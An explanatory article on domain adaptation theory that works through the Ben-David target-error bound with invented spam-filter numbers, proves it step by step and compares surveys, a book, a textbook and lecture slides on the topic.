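# Domain adaptation theory in transfer learning surveys, books and lectures

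## Training on one distribution and predicting on another

Domain adaptation is the problem of training a classifier on labelled examples from one probability distribution and using it on examples from another, where few or no labels are available. A classifier is any rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Most of statistical learning theory covers the case where training and test examples come from the same distribution. Domain adaptation theory covers what can still be proved when the distributions differ. It is part of transfer learning, the reuse of what a model has learned from one task or data source on another, and deals with the case where the task stays the same but the data change.

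*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical user who trains a spam filter on a corporate mailbox and then imports its settings into the mail program on a home computer. Nearly all the training mail was professional. At home, the filter classifies many personal emails as spam because their content and attachments differ from those of business mail and their senders' addresses are less uniform. These errors can occur even if the user's idea of spam has not changed.

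Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that every email is either business or private mail, and that each kind looks the same in both mailboxes. Filter A gets 2% of business mail and 30% of private mail wrong. The work mailbox holds 95% business mail, so A's error there is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.034. The home mailbox holds only 20% business mail, so A's error rises to 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.244, about seven times as high. Filter B gets 4% of business mail and 5% of private mail wrong, so its error is 0.0405 at work and 0.048 at home. Anyone who compared the two filters only on work mail would pick A, even though B's error at home is about a fifth of A's.

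### Definitions

Let X be the set of possible emails, and let the label be 1 for spam and 0 for everything else. The notation below mostly follows *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009), whose central bound the surveys and lectures repeat.

- A domain is a distribution over inputs together with a rule for labelling them: ⟨D_S, f_S⟩ for the source (work mail), ⟨D_T, f_T⟩ for the target (home mail).
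- The marginal distribution is the distribution of the inputs without their labels: D_S or D_T alone.
- The labelling function gives the probability that an input has label 1: f: X → [0, 1]. Values strictly between 0 and 1 allow for emails that the user would sometimes call spam and sometimes not.
- The hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers from which the learner chooses: h: X → {0, 1} for each h in H.
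- The source error is the probability that h is wrong on an example from the source: ε_S(h) = E|h(x) − f_S(x)|, with x drawn from D_S. The target error ε_T(h) is the same quantity with D_T and f_T.
- The disagreement between two classifiers is the probability that they give different labels: ε_S(h, h′) = Pr[h(x) ≠ h′(x)], with x drawn from D_S, and likewise ε_T(h, h′) for the target.
- Covariate shift means that the inputs have different distributions but each input keeps its label probabilities: D_S ≠ D_T, and f_S(x) = f_T(x) for every x.

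Redko and colleagues define a domain as a joint distribution over inputs and labels. This is equivalent to defining it by a marginal distribution over inputs and the label probabilities for each input, since a joint distribution splits into those two parts.

Disagreement is the least familiar item on the list, but the theory relies on it heavily because measuring it requires no true labels. The user can run filters A and B over a home mailbox that nobody has sorted and count how often they differ. If A and B never make a mistake on the same email, they disagree on 6% of business mail and 35% of private mail, which gives a disagreement of 0.0745 in the work mailbox and 0.292 in the home mailbox. From these figures, the user can tell that something has changed between the mailboxes, but not which filter is right.

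Covariate shift assumes that the user would label any given email the same way wherever it arrived. The assumption fails for a gym's newsletter that she reports as spam at work and reads at home. Redko and colleagues describe domain adaptation as the setting in which the task does not change, but the bound of Ben-David and colleagues allows the two labelling rules to differ, as long as some classifier in H does well under both.

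### The ordinary bound, and where it breaks

When training and test examples share a distribution, the ordinary generalization bound applies. With high probability over the choice of the training sample, the true error of every classifier in H exceeds its training error by at most an amount that shrinks as the sample grows and increases as H gets richer.

The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For example, suppose H consists of straight lines in the plane, each labelling one side 1 and the other side 0. These lines can produce all eight labellings of three points that are not on a common line, but they cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points, so the VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension need not match the number of parameters. Redko and colleagues recall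 a family built from the sine function that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

In their version of the bound, the gap is √((4/m)(V ln(2em/V) + ln(4/δ))), where m is the number of training examples, V is the VC dimension and δ is the probability that the bound fails. An email filter that separates two classes with a straight line, using two numerical features, has V = 3. With δ = 0.05, its gap is about 0.12 for 10,000 emails and about 0.04 for 100,000.

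Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove the result for finite classes in a way that makes it easy to find the step that fails when the distribution changes. For a classifier chosen before seeing the sample, each training example is scored 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Each example comes from the distribution D, so the expected value of each score is the true error on D. The training error is the average of the m scores, so its expected value is also the true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the training error differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²). The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the chance that this happens for any classifier in the class is at most 2|H| exp(−2mε²), where |H| is the number of classifiers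 in the class.

If the training emails come from work but the user wants to filter email at home, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound still hold. However, the expected training error is now ε_S(h), the error on work email, and the argument doesn't relate it to ε_T(h), the error on home email. With 10,000 work emails, the probability that filter A's training error differs from 0.034 by more than 0.02 is below one in a thousand, but its error on home email is still 0.244. Training on more work email would only make the estimate of the work error more precise.

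### The central bound

The missing piece is a link between the two errors, and Ben-David and colleagues supply one. For every classifier h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ.

The target error is at most the source error, plus half the HΔH-divergence between the two domains, plus the joint error. The proof is short and uses the triangle inequality for disagreements.

The source error is how often the filter is wrong on work mail. Labelled work mail is enough to estimate it, and the ordinary bound limits the sampling error.

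The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest difference between the domains in how often two classifiers from H disagree: d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) = 2 sup |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|, where the supremum runs over all pairs h, h′ in H. The name comes from the symmetric difference, the set of inputs on which exactly one of two classifiers outputs 1. Changes in the mail that don't affect how often any two filters in H disagree add nothing to the divergence. For example, different fonts in home mail add nothing if no filter in H responds to fonts, directly or through some other feature. Estimating the divergence requires emails from both mailboxes but no labels.

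The constant in the bound depends on how a text defines the divergence. *Lecture 2* (Feng and Tian, 2024), a set of slides from a short course on the statistics of transfer learning, defines it without the factor of two, so the same inequality appears there without the one half.

The joint error λ = min [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)] over h in H is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is small, at least one filter in H works in both mailboxes, even if nobody knows which. No such filter exists if λ is large, and a low error at work is then no reason to expect a low error at home. Estimating λ requires target labels because its definition includes the target error. λ can be large even under covariate shift, since a user can label her mail consistently across both mailboxes while H contains no filter that suits both.

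Suppose H contains only filters A and B. Half the divergence is the difference between how often they disagree at home and at work, 0.292 − 0.0745 = 0.2175. The two errors add up to 0.278 for A and 0.0885 for B, so λ is the smaller sum, 0.0885. These values give the following bounds.

| Filter | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Upper limit on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
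| A | 0.034 | 0.2175 | 0.0885 | 0.340 | 0.244 |
| B | 0.0405 | 0.2175 | 0.0885 | 0.3465 | 0.048 |

Both limits are correct, but the one for B is very loose. They also rank the filters in the wrong order, because the divergence and λ are the same for every classifier in H, so within a fixed class the bound ranks classifiers by source error alone. The user can learn from the bound that moving house is risky for filters of this kind, but not that she should switch to B.

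Adding classifiers to H can only lower λ, since the minimum is taken over more candidates, and can only raise the divergence, since more pairs might expose a difference between the distributions. Ben-David and colleagues also stress that their guarantee is relative. Because they make no strong assumption about how the two distributions relate, they bound the target error only relative to the error of the best joint classifier in H, however large that error is.

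### What the target has supplied

How much of the bound the user can fill in depends on what the home mailbox contains.

| Data from the target | Source error | HΔH-divergence | Joint error λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | can estimate | cannot estimate | cannot estimate |
| Unlabelled examples | can estimate | can estimate | cannot estimate |
| Labelled examples | can estimate | can estimate | can estimate |

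On the day she opens the private account, there is no target data. Feng and Tian give self-driving cars as a case where target test data may be hard to collect. The inequality still holds, but only the source error is known, and the other two terms could be anything from negligible to large enough to make the bound vacuous. Feng and Tian's slides present the HΔH bound under the heading "No target data", which can mislead a student. The heading accurately describes training, which uses only source examples, but estimating the divergence still requires unlabelled examples from the target.

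A month later the account holds thousands of emails that nobody has sorted. This is unsupervised domain adaptation, the situation that most of the theory addresses. The user can now estimate the divergence, provided H has finite VC dimension, but she still can't estimate λ. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, call a method conservative if it picks the classifier from labelled source data alone and uses the unlabelled target sample only to judge how well that classifier will do. A non-conservative method lets the target sample influence the choice, for instance by giving extra weight to work emails that resemble home mail. They show that such reweighting can also raise the target error sharply. But Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which unlabelled target data provably helps learning.

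Then the user starts marking messages in her home mail as spam. These labels change the problem more than any amount of unlabelled mail, because the ordinary bound applies again. If the marked emails are a random sample of home mail, the expected value of the average error on them is the target error. But she has marked very few, so Ben-David and colleagues study learners that minimise a weighted sum of the two training errors, α times the target error plus (1 − α) times the source error. The learner uses only work mail when α = 0 and only home mail when α = 1. Their bound multiplies the divergence and λ by (1 − α), so a larger α reduces the effect of the difference between the mailboxes but makes the learner depend more on a small sample.

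The best compromise depends on how many labels she has. Let A be half the estimated divergence plus its sampling error plus λ. Redko and colleagues report that the α that minimises an approximate form of the bound reaches 1 once there are about V/A² labelled target examples. For V = 50 and A = 0.1, that is 5,000 emails. Beyond that point, according to the bound, the old work mail does more harm than good.

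## Which surveys, books and lectures to use

*A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010), the standard survey, classifies the field's problems and methods but gives no bound on the target error, which is the central result of domain adaptation theory. *Advances in Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2019) is a book that covers the theory, and Redko and colleagues shortened it into a survey in 2020. Pan and Yang also wrote a general textbook with two co-authors, *Transfer Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), published by Cambridge University Press. The most recent of the five sources is a set of slides that Feng and Tian first used in a one-day course at the University of Connecticut in May 2024, available on Tian's Columbia web page.

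| Text | Bound on target error | Proof | Impossibility theorems | Exercises or worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Yang, survey (2010) | No | No | No | Short illustrations and a table of published results |
| Redko and colleagues, book (2019) | Yes, several families | Yes | Yes, a whole chapter | Publishers list none |
| Redko and colleagues, survey (2020) | Yes, several families | No | Yes, without proofs | Small illustrated examples |
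| Yang and colleagues, textbook (2020) | Check chapter 10, on theory | Check chapter 10 | Check chapter 10 | A bookseller lists some |
| Feng and Tian, slides (2024) | Yes, three versions | Yes, the main steps | Yes, with examples in place of full proofs | Worked examples |

### How the texts divide up the field

Pan and Yang define a domain as a feature space and a distribution over inputs. They put the labels in the task, which consists of a set of possible labels and a function that predicts them. Ben-David and colleagues instead include the labelling function in the domain, which affects what counts as domain adaptation. If the user treats the gym's newsletter differently at work and at home, her task has changed under Pan and Yang's definition, but only the domain has changed under Ben-David and colleagues' definition.

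Pan and Yang distinguish three settings:

- **Inductive transfer learning.** The target task differs from the source task, whether or not the domains differ, and the learner has some labelled target data. With source labels, this resembles multi-task learning, except that only performance on the target matters. Without them, it resembles self-taught learning, which extracts useful features from unlabelled source data.
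- **Transductive transfer learning.** The task is the same but the domains differ. The learner has plenty of labelled source data and some unlabelled target data. Domain adaptation is the case in which both domains share a feature space and only the distribution of inputs changes.
- **Unsupervised transfer learning.** The tasks differ and neither domain has labels. The aim is to cluster the target data, say, or to reduce the number of features.

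The terms "transductive" and "unsupervised" can confuse a student who has met them elsewhere. In ordinary machine learning, a transductive learner must see all its test examples during training and cannot handle new ones later. Pan and Yang require only that some unlabelled target examples be available during training. "Unsupervised" is more confusing because its meaning varies between the texts. *Transfer Learning*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, keeps the 2010 definitions of domain and task but regroups the settings by what target data is available.

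| Text | Meaning of "unsupervised transfer learning" | Name for the case with labelled work mail and unlabelled home mail |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and Yang | Different tasks, no labels in either domain | Transductive |
| Redko and colleagues, survey | Different tasks and different input distributions | Transductive |
| Yang and colleagues | Only unlabelled data in the target | Unsupervised |

So unsupervised domain adaptation is a form of unsupervised transfer learning in the Cambridge textbook but not in either survey.

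Redko and colleagues don't mention labels in their definition. Their example goes from filtering spam in one user's mail to detecting hoaxes on web pages, and it doesn't rule out labelled hoaxes. If some hoaxes were labelled, Pan and Yang would call the same problem inductive. The difference may come from a table in Pan and Yang's survey, which classifies the settings by domains and tasks alone. Anyone who took the definitions from that table would leave out the condition on labels. The table also requires identical domains for inductive transfer, as Redko and colleagues do, while Pan and Yang's text allows the domains to differ.

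Pan and Yang classify spam filtering differently from Redko and colleagues. Pan and Yang describe a 2006 competition in which entrants adapted a filter trained on some users' mail to a new user, and they call this inductive transfer. Redko and colleagues use a filter that moves from one user to another as their example of transductive transfer. By Pan and Yang's definition, the problem is inductive only if the users disagree about what spam is, but Pan and Yang mention only that the mail has a different distribution.

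*Lecture 1* (Feng and Tian, 2024) gives the classification that suits the bounds best, based on which part of the joint distribution has changed. Besides covariate shift, it distinguishes posterior drift, in which only the label probabilities change, and concept drift, in which the distribution of inputs changes as well. The first bound in Feng and Tian's second lecture has separate terms for the change in inputs and the change in label probabilities, so a student can see how much each adds to the bound. Terminology matters more to a student who has to read several of these texts than the title of one *Lecture 1* slide, "Terminologies do not matter", suggests.

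Pan and Yang organise the methods by asking what to transfer, how to transfer it and when. They give four answers to "what". A learner can reweight and reuse source examples, find features that work in both domains, share model parameters between the tasks, or carry over relationships among the data, for instance by matching professors and students in a university with managers and workers in a company. By 2010, researchers had used the last two approaches only in the inductive setting. Yang and colleagues give each of the four families its own chapter, but they list them as answers to "how".

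The bounds address when to transfer, the question that gets the least space. Pan and Yang observe that most research on what and how to transfer assumes that the source and target are related, and the 2020 textbook repeats the remark almost word for word. Pan and Yang's definition of "related" doesn't help a user decide, since any explicit or implicit relationship between the two feature spaces is enough. The central bound instead uses two quantities, the HΔH-divergence and the joint error λ.

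### Where to find the bounds and the proofs

Pan and Yang's section "Transfer Bounds and Negative Transfer" takes up less than a page. In it they mention that Mahmud and Ray proved bounds using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, but they don't state any of them. Elsewhere they describe in one sentence the bounds of Blitzer and colleagues for learners that minimise a weighted sum of source and target error. They also cite the 2006 paper that introduced the first bounds of this family. In the accepted manuscript, however, they attribute it to the wrong pair of authors and mention only an experiment in which a feature-learning method made two domains more alike, not the bound.

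The book is the place for full proofs. In the chapter list that ISTE, one of its two publishers, gives for the 208-page volume, Redko and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Statistical learning theory
2. The domain adaptation problem
3. The first divergence-based bounds
4. Impossibility theorems
5. Bounds with integral probability metrics, which measure the largest difference in the average value of any function from a chosen set
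6. PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the average error of a weighted collection of classifiers
7. Theory based on properties of the learning algorithm
8. Iterative adaptation methods

Elsevier, the other publisher, puts the impossibility results in the eighth of nine chapters. The 2020 survey follows ISTE's order, which is also better for teaching. Once students have seen that a small divergence and a small λ guarantee a low target error, they should soon learn what happens when either is large.

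Redko and colleagues shortened the book into a survey by leaving out the chapter on iterative methods, all the proofs and most of the mathematical development. For the proofs and mathematical development, they refer readers to the book or the original papers. The survey is free and somewhat more up to date than the book, and it opens with two tables that help readers find results.

The first table lists learning bounds in 24 rows. Each row gives the type of problem, the branch of learning theory behind the proof, the measure of difference between the domains, and whether the bound contains a non-estimable term, meaning one that cannot be computed without target labels. Redko and colleagues mark 16 of the 24 rows as having one, so most alternatives to the bound of Ben-David and colleagues have a term similar to its λ. The second table lists seven groups of hardness results with the assumptions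 behind each. Five concern targets with no data or only unlabelled data, and two concern targets with labels.

Redko and colleagues expect a reader who is comfortable with expectations, suprema and high-probability statements. Their background section covers five ways to prove an ordinary generalization bound, because the later sections build on all of them:

- the VC dimension;
- the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well classifiers in H can match random labels;
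- the PAC-Bayesian approach, which compares weights placed on the classifiers before and after training;
- uniform stability, which limits how much the loss can change when one training example is removed;
- algorithmic robustness, which requires similar losses on training and test examples that lie close together.

Each topic gets little more than a definition and a theorem, which is enough to refresh a reader's memory. For anyone who has never proved a generalization bound, the early chapters of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook are a better place to start.

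Feng and Tian's second lecture is an easier introduction. They begin with a bound that adds two terms to the source error: the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any event, and the average difference between the two labelling functions. After deriving the bound line by line, they point out that the derivation needlessly considers every possible event, including events that no pair of classifiers in H could disagree on. Restricting the events to disagreements within H leads to the HΔH-divergence. This order works well in a classroom because students see why the new quantity is useful before they learn its definition. The third bound extends the argument to other loss functions, including those for regression.

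The rest of the lecture covers learning with a few target labels, posterior drift, the hardness results, and asymmetric measures of similarity between source and target. Feng and Tian describe their aim in the first lecture as intuition, methodology and simple theoretical justification, and expect students who finish the course to be able to read most papers in the field. That seems optimistic for one day, but it does indicate the level. They take most of their definitions from Redko and colleagues, so a student can move from the slides to the survey or the book without having to reconcile many definitions.

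Readers still have to convert between definitions, however, and the differences can change a result. Redko and colleagues state their opening bound with an L¹-distance, defined as twice the largest difference in probability, while Feng and Tian use the largest difference itself in the same kind of bound. A factor of one half cancels the similar mismatch in the HΔH-divergence, but no such factor appears here, so Redko and colleagues' bound is looser.

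The largest difference in probability between the two mailboxes is 0.75, the gap between their shares of business mail. Suppose the user labels each email the same way in both. For filter A, whose source error is 0.034, Feng and Tian's version bounds the target error at 0.784, while the HΔH-divergence bound is 0.340. The survey's version gives 1.534, which is vacuous because it exceeds 1. A teacher who combines the two texts should choose one definition and derive the inequality from it.

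### Examples, exercises and misprints

A teacher can't rely on any of these texts for homework problems. A bookseller's catalogue record for the Cambridge textbook by Yang and colleagues includes the phrase "Worked examples or Exercises", but only in a line about illustrations, next to the number of line drawings. The phrase may not mean that the book has exercises, so a teacher would need to check the book itself before planning a course around its problems.

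Feng and Tian's examples are small enough to turn into exercises. One, which they take from Mansour and colleagues, has only two possible inputs, a and b. The first source contains only a, always with label 0, and the second contains only b, always with label 1. The target is an equal mixture of the two. Suppose a separate predictor is trained on each source and learns a constant, 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Any weighted average of these predictors is also a constant, c. Its absolute error is c on input a and 1 − c on input b, so its average error on the target is ½ whatever the weights. A predictor trained on the pooled data can instead predict 0 for a and 1 for b, and make no errors. Students can verify this in a few lines and see that combining trained models differs from combining their data.

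Another example shows that the bound can be loose when the divergence is large. The source inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, the target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and every classifier in H labels an input 1 if it lies below some threshold. The correct threshold is ½ in both domains. The divergence term in the bound is ½, because the interval from 0 to 1 contains all of the target distribution but only half of the source distribution. Yet the target error of any threshold is at most twice its source error. A threshold of 0.6 has source error 0.05 and target error 0.10, while the bound guarantees only that the target error is at most 0.55. Feng and Tian use the example to introduce the transfer exponent of Hanneke and Kpotufe, which relates the two errors directly and can change if the source and target are swapped.

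The slides also contain slips that could slow down a careful student. In the derivation of the HΔH bound, the first line sets the target error of the learned classifier equal to the target error of a reference classifier plus the disagreement between the two. By the triangle inequality, the learned classifier's error is only at most that sum. For instance, the two classifiers can disagree on emails that the learned classifier gets right, which increases the sum but not the learned classifier's error. The conclusion still holds because the next step needs only the inequality.

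A misprint in Pan and Yang's survey matters more, because a programmer might copy it. To estimate target error from source examples under covariate shift, a learner should weight each example by its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. Pan and Yang set up the argument correctly but invert this ratio when they simplify it, and they repeat the mistake when they describe the algorithms that estimate the ratio.

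In the mailbox example, private mail makes up 5% of the source and 80% of the target, so each private email should get a weight of 16 and each business email about 0.21. With these weights, the estimated errors from the work mailbox are 0.244 for filter A and 0.048 for filter B, the same as their errors on home mail. If the ratio is inverted and the weights are rescaled to average 1, the estimates become about 0.020 for A and 0.040 for B. The user would then wrongly conclude that A is the better filter for her home mail, where it makes five times as many mistakes as B.

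Pan and Yang's table of published results is still useful to practitioners, especially the part on product reviews. Blitzer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of one kind of product and tested them on another, using twelve pairs drawn from books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. They compared an unadapted classifier with two versions of structural correspondence learning, a method for finding features that play the same role in both domains. Both versions improved accuracy in ten of the pairs, for example from 72.8% to 76.8% and 79.7% for classifiers trained on DVD reviews and tested on book reviews. In the other two pairs, both versions lowered accuracy, for example from 70.9% to 66.1% and 68.6% for classifiers trained on reviews of kitchen goods and tested on book reviews.

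Pan and Yang conclude from the whole table that appropriately designed methods can improve performance significantly. The figures support that, but a user with unlabelled reviews of a new product also needs to know whether her pair of domains is one of the bad ones, and she can't determine that from accuracies on other people's datasets.

### Recommendations

**A beginner** should read the first five pages of Pan and Yang for the vocabulary, then Feng and Tian's slides. The slides are free, and anyone may use them for teaching with acknowledgement. They derive the main bounds in steps short enough to check by hand, and they include the impossibility theorems, which show that similar-looking source and target data is not enough for adaptation to succeed.

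Feng and Tian's slides have little connecting text. They give the sampling error as C√(V/n), where V is the VC dimension and n the number of source examples, but they don't give the constant C or explain what the VC dimension is. A student working alone will need Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook to understand the VC dimension, and the explicit formula in Redko and colleagues' survey if she wants to calculate the bound.

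**A practitioner** with a model and a new dataset who wants to choose a method will get more from the Cambridge textbook. Its 390 pages and 23 chapters cover the four families of methods, followed by adversarial transfer, few-shot learning and privacy, among other topics. Seven chapters deal with applications such as computer vision, recommender systems and bioinformatics, and one covers theory. The book is six years old, and its introduction uses BERT, a Google language model from 2018, as an example of recent progress in pretraining, so for current models it explains the ideas better than the practice.

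The bound shows that the distance between two domains' features is not enough to predict whether transfer will work, so one piece of advice in the book's introduction needs correcting. Yang and colleagues write there that transfer can be fruitful when two domains are close and may do harm when they are far apart, and they suggest measuring the distance through features of the data, such as pixels or words. But two people can receive exactly the same emails and disagree about which ones are spam. The distance between their mailboxes is then zero, but λ is large, and a filter trained for one person will work badly for the other. In the threshold example, by contrast, a large distance does little damage. A practitioner should treat the distance as one reason for suspicion and plan to label some target data.

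The slides *Transfer Learning* (Long, 2020), from a talk at a Chinese data mining conference, are a useful supplement for someone who already trains neural networks. They cover the classic theory, newer versions based on margins and localization, and how to validate a model and calibrate its confidence when the data have changed, which general introductions tend to neglect. *Trustworthy Transfer Learning*, a survey from 2025, has newer references. It treats domain adaptation as one of several forms of transfer, alongside out-of-distribution generalization and self-taught learning, and covers privacy, bias and poisoned data as well as whether knowledge transfers. Its breadth suits a reader who wants an overview of recent work better than one who wants to learn a single bound thoroughly.

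**A theory student** should use the book by Redko and colleagues alongside the survey. The survey's tables list the results and their assumptions, and the book gives the arguments. Trying to prove a theorem from the survey before opening the book is good practice and partly makes up for the lack of exercises. ISTE sells the hardcover for 120 dollars. A student without access to the book can follow the survey's citations to the original papers, starting with Ben-David and colleagues' paper.

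The book appeared in 2019, so it's worth finishing with the last part of Feng and Tian's second lecture, which covers the transfer exponent and a measure that Cai and Wei published in 2021 for cases where the label probabilities change. Feng and Tian also explain why such measures don't contradict the impossibility theorems, which show that a divergence term is necessary in the worst case. A particular pair of domains can be far more favourable.

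## Proving the basic bound

### Starting from total variation

The simplest bound on the target error adds two penalties to the source error, one for the change in the inputs and one for the change in the labels:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_T|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|}.

E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs. The L¹-distance d₁ is twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any event. Redko and colleagues credit this bound to the 2006 paper *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, but Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues only define the distance there and then reject it as impossible to compute from finite samples. The bound and its proof are in the 2009 paper by Ben-David and colleagues.

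The proof starts with a filter's error on work mail, then changes the labels and the mail in turn. Scoring the filter on the same mail by the labels the user would give at home changes the error by at most the average difference between the two labelling functions on work mail. Replacing the work mail with home mail, while keeping the home labels, changes the error by at most the largest difference in any event's probability between work mail and home mail, which is only half of d₁.

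Changing the mail before the labels gives the same result, except that the difference between the labelling functions is averaged over home mail instead of work mail. The bound uses the smaller of the two averages. If the gym's newsletter is the only email that the user labels differently at work and at home, and it makes up 1% of work mail and 3% of home mail, the label term is 0.01.

Ben-David and colleagues replaced d₁ partly because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two random samples of emails with detailed numerical features will rarely have a point in common, even if both come from the same mailbox. The event "this email is in the first sample" then has frequency 1 in the first sample and 0 in the second, so the distance between the samples takes its maximum value of 2 even though the true distance is zero.

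The other reason is that d₁ ignores the hypothesis class. Suppose the filters use only a spam score from 1 to 100, and the two mail programs round it differently, so that every score is even at work and odd at home. The fifty possible values are equally likely in each mailbox. The event "the score is odd" has probability 0 at work and 1 at home, so d₁ = 2 and the bound is vacuous for every filter. But the rounding would barely affect a filter that flags all scores at or above some threshold.

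### Regions where two classifiers disagree

Let H be the set of these threshold filters. A filter with threshold 61 and one with threshold 70 disagree only on the scores from 61 to 69. Any two filters in H disagree on an interval of this kind, or on nothing if their thresholds are equal.

HΔH is the collection of all such regions of disagreement, so for thresholds on a line its members are intervals. In the texts, each member appears as a function h(x) ⊕ h′(x), where ⊕ is "exclusive or". The HΔH-divergence is d₁ with the events restricted to these regions, so it cannot exceed d₁.

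Consecutive scores alternate between even and odd, so the numbers of even and odd scores in an interval differ by at most one. Each score has probability 0.02 in its own mailbox, so the largest difference is 0.02 and the divergence is 0.04. If the user regards scores of 61 and above as spam in both mailboxes, the filter with threshold 61 is perfect and λ = 0. A filter with threshold 70 misclassifies four of the fifty scores at work and five of the fifty at home, so its errors are 0.08 and 0.10. The central bound gives 0.08 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.10, which equals the error at home.

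In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues used a simpler divergence, twice the largest difference between the domains in how often a single classifier outputs 1. To see why the definition needs pairs of classifiers instead, suppose H contains two filters, one that flags emails with the word "prize" and one that flags emails with the word "winner". At work, half of the emails contain both words and half contain neither. At home, half contain only "prize" and half contain only "winner". In both mailboxes, the user considers an email spam exactly when it contains "prize".

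Each filter flags half of the mail in each mailbox, so the simpler divergence is zero. The "prize" filter is always right, so λ = 0. The "winner" filter makes no mistakes at work but gets every home email wrong. The 2006 theorem wrongly implies that, apart from sampling error, this filter makes no mistakes at home either. The HΔH-divergence detects the change because the two filters never disagree at work and always disagree at home.

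In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2007), Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues restated the theorem with the HΔH-divergence and the factor of one half, calling the change "a small correction". The theorem is false for some hypothesis classes without this correction, so teachers who assign the 2006 paper should also assign the corrected version.

### The proof, line by line

Let h be any classifier in H, and let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source and target errors, so that ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ. The proof has four lines:

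1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)
2. ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)
3. ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T)
4. = ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ.

Line 1 is the triangle inequality on the target. If h is wrong about a home email, either h* is wrong about it too or the two classifiers disagree. This is true of each email separately, so the inequality holds on average under any distribution.

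The proof depends on how error is measured. Feng and Tian's second lecture, *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions* (2024), extends it to any bounded, symmetric loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. The lecture gives |y − y′|^q with q ≥ 1 as an example for regression, but squared error (q = 2) violates the triangle inequality. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

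Line 2 replaces disagreement on home mail with disagreement on work mail. Because h and h* both belong to H, the region where they disagree is in HΔH, and its probability differs between the domains by at most half the divergence. This step uses no labels, and it is the only one that requires both classifiers to be in H. The survey by Redko and colleagues misprints this condition, stating the inequality for pairs from HΔH instead of H. That version fails in the rounding example, where two intervals can disagree on two separate stretches of scores, and the probability of such a region can differ between the domains by 0.04, twice what the inequality allows.

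Line 3 applies the triangle inequality on the source. If h and h* disagree about a work email, at least one of them is wrong about it. Line 4 only replaces the sum of h*'s two errors with λ.

The proof doesn't assume covariate shift or any overlap between the two distributions. In the rounding example, the distributions have no score in common.

The two filters from the first section show where the bound becomes loose. Filter B has the smaller sum of errors, so it is h*. The table gives the value of the right-hand side after each line.

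| Stage of the proof | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual target error | 0.244 | 0.048 |
| After line 1 | 0.340 | 0.048 |
| After line 2 | 0.340 | 0.2655 |
| After line 3 | 0.340 | 0.3465 |

For A, all of the looseness comes from line 1. B misclassifies 4.8% of home mail, and line 1 counts these emails twice, once as B's errors and once as disagreements with A, although A classifies them correctly. For B, line 1 is exact because B never disagrees with itself. Line 2 still adds 0.2175, the largest difference for any pair of filters, and line 3 adds B's source error twice.

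Lines 1 to 3 hold for any classifier in H in place of h*, and the one with the smallest sum of errors gives the best bound. Feng and Tian also replace h* with the classifier that has the lowest target error. For a classifier trained on the source, the resulting bound begins with the lowest target error in H, which is convenient for working out how much is lost by not training on the target.

They also point out that the newer bounds aren't always better. Suppose the user keeps filter A at work, so the source and target are the same. The total-variation bound gives A's true error, 0.034. The HΔH bound gives 0.102, because λ adds the error of the best filter twice.

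### The bound with finite samples

The user doesn't know the true divergence, only two collections of emails. The finite-sample theorem of Ben-David and colleagues replaces the true divergence with d̂_HΔH, the same quantity with frequencies in the samples in place of probabilities. Let each sample contain m′ unlabelled emails drawn at random from its domain, and let V be the VC dimension of H. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

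ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4√((2V log(2m′) + log(2/δ))/m′) + λ.

The square-root term allows for the difference between the sample divergence and the true one. It contains 2V rather than V because HΔH is a richer collection than H. For thresholds on a line, for example, V = 1, while the intervals that make up HΔH have VC dimension 2. Ben-David and colleagues justify the doubling in general with a single sentence about networks of linear threshold units, so a student using another kind of classifier should check that it holds.

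The constant 4 could be reduced to 2, because it comes from a lemma about the whole divergence and the bound uses only half of it. With V = 3, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 emails from each mailbox, this would reduce the term from about 0.32 to about 0.16.

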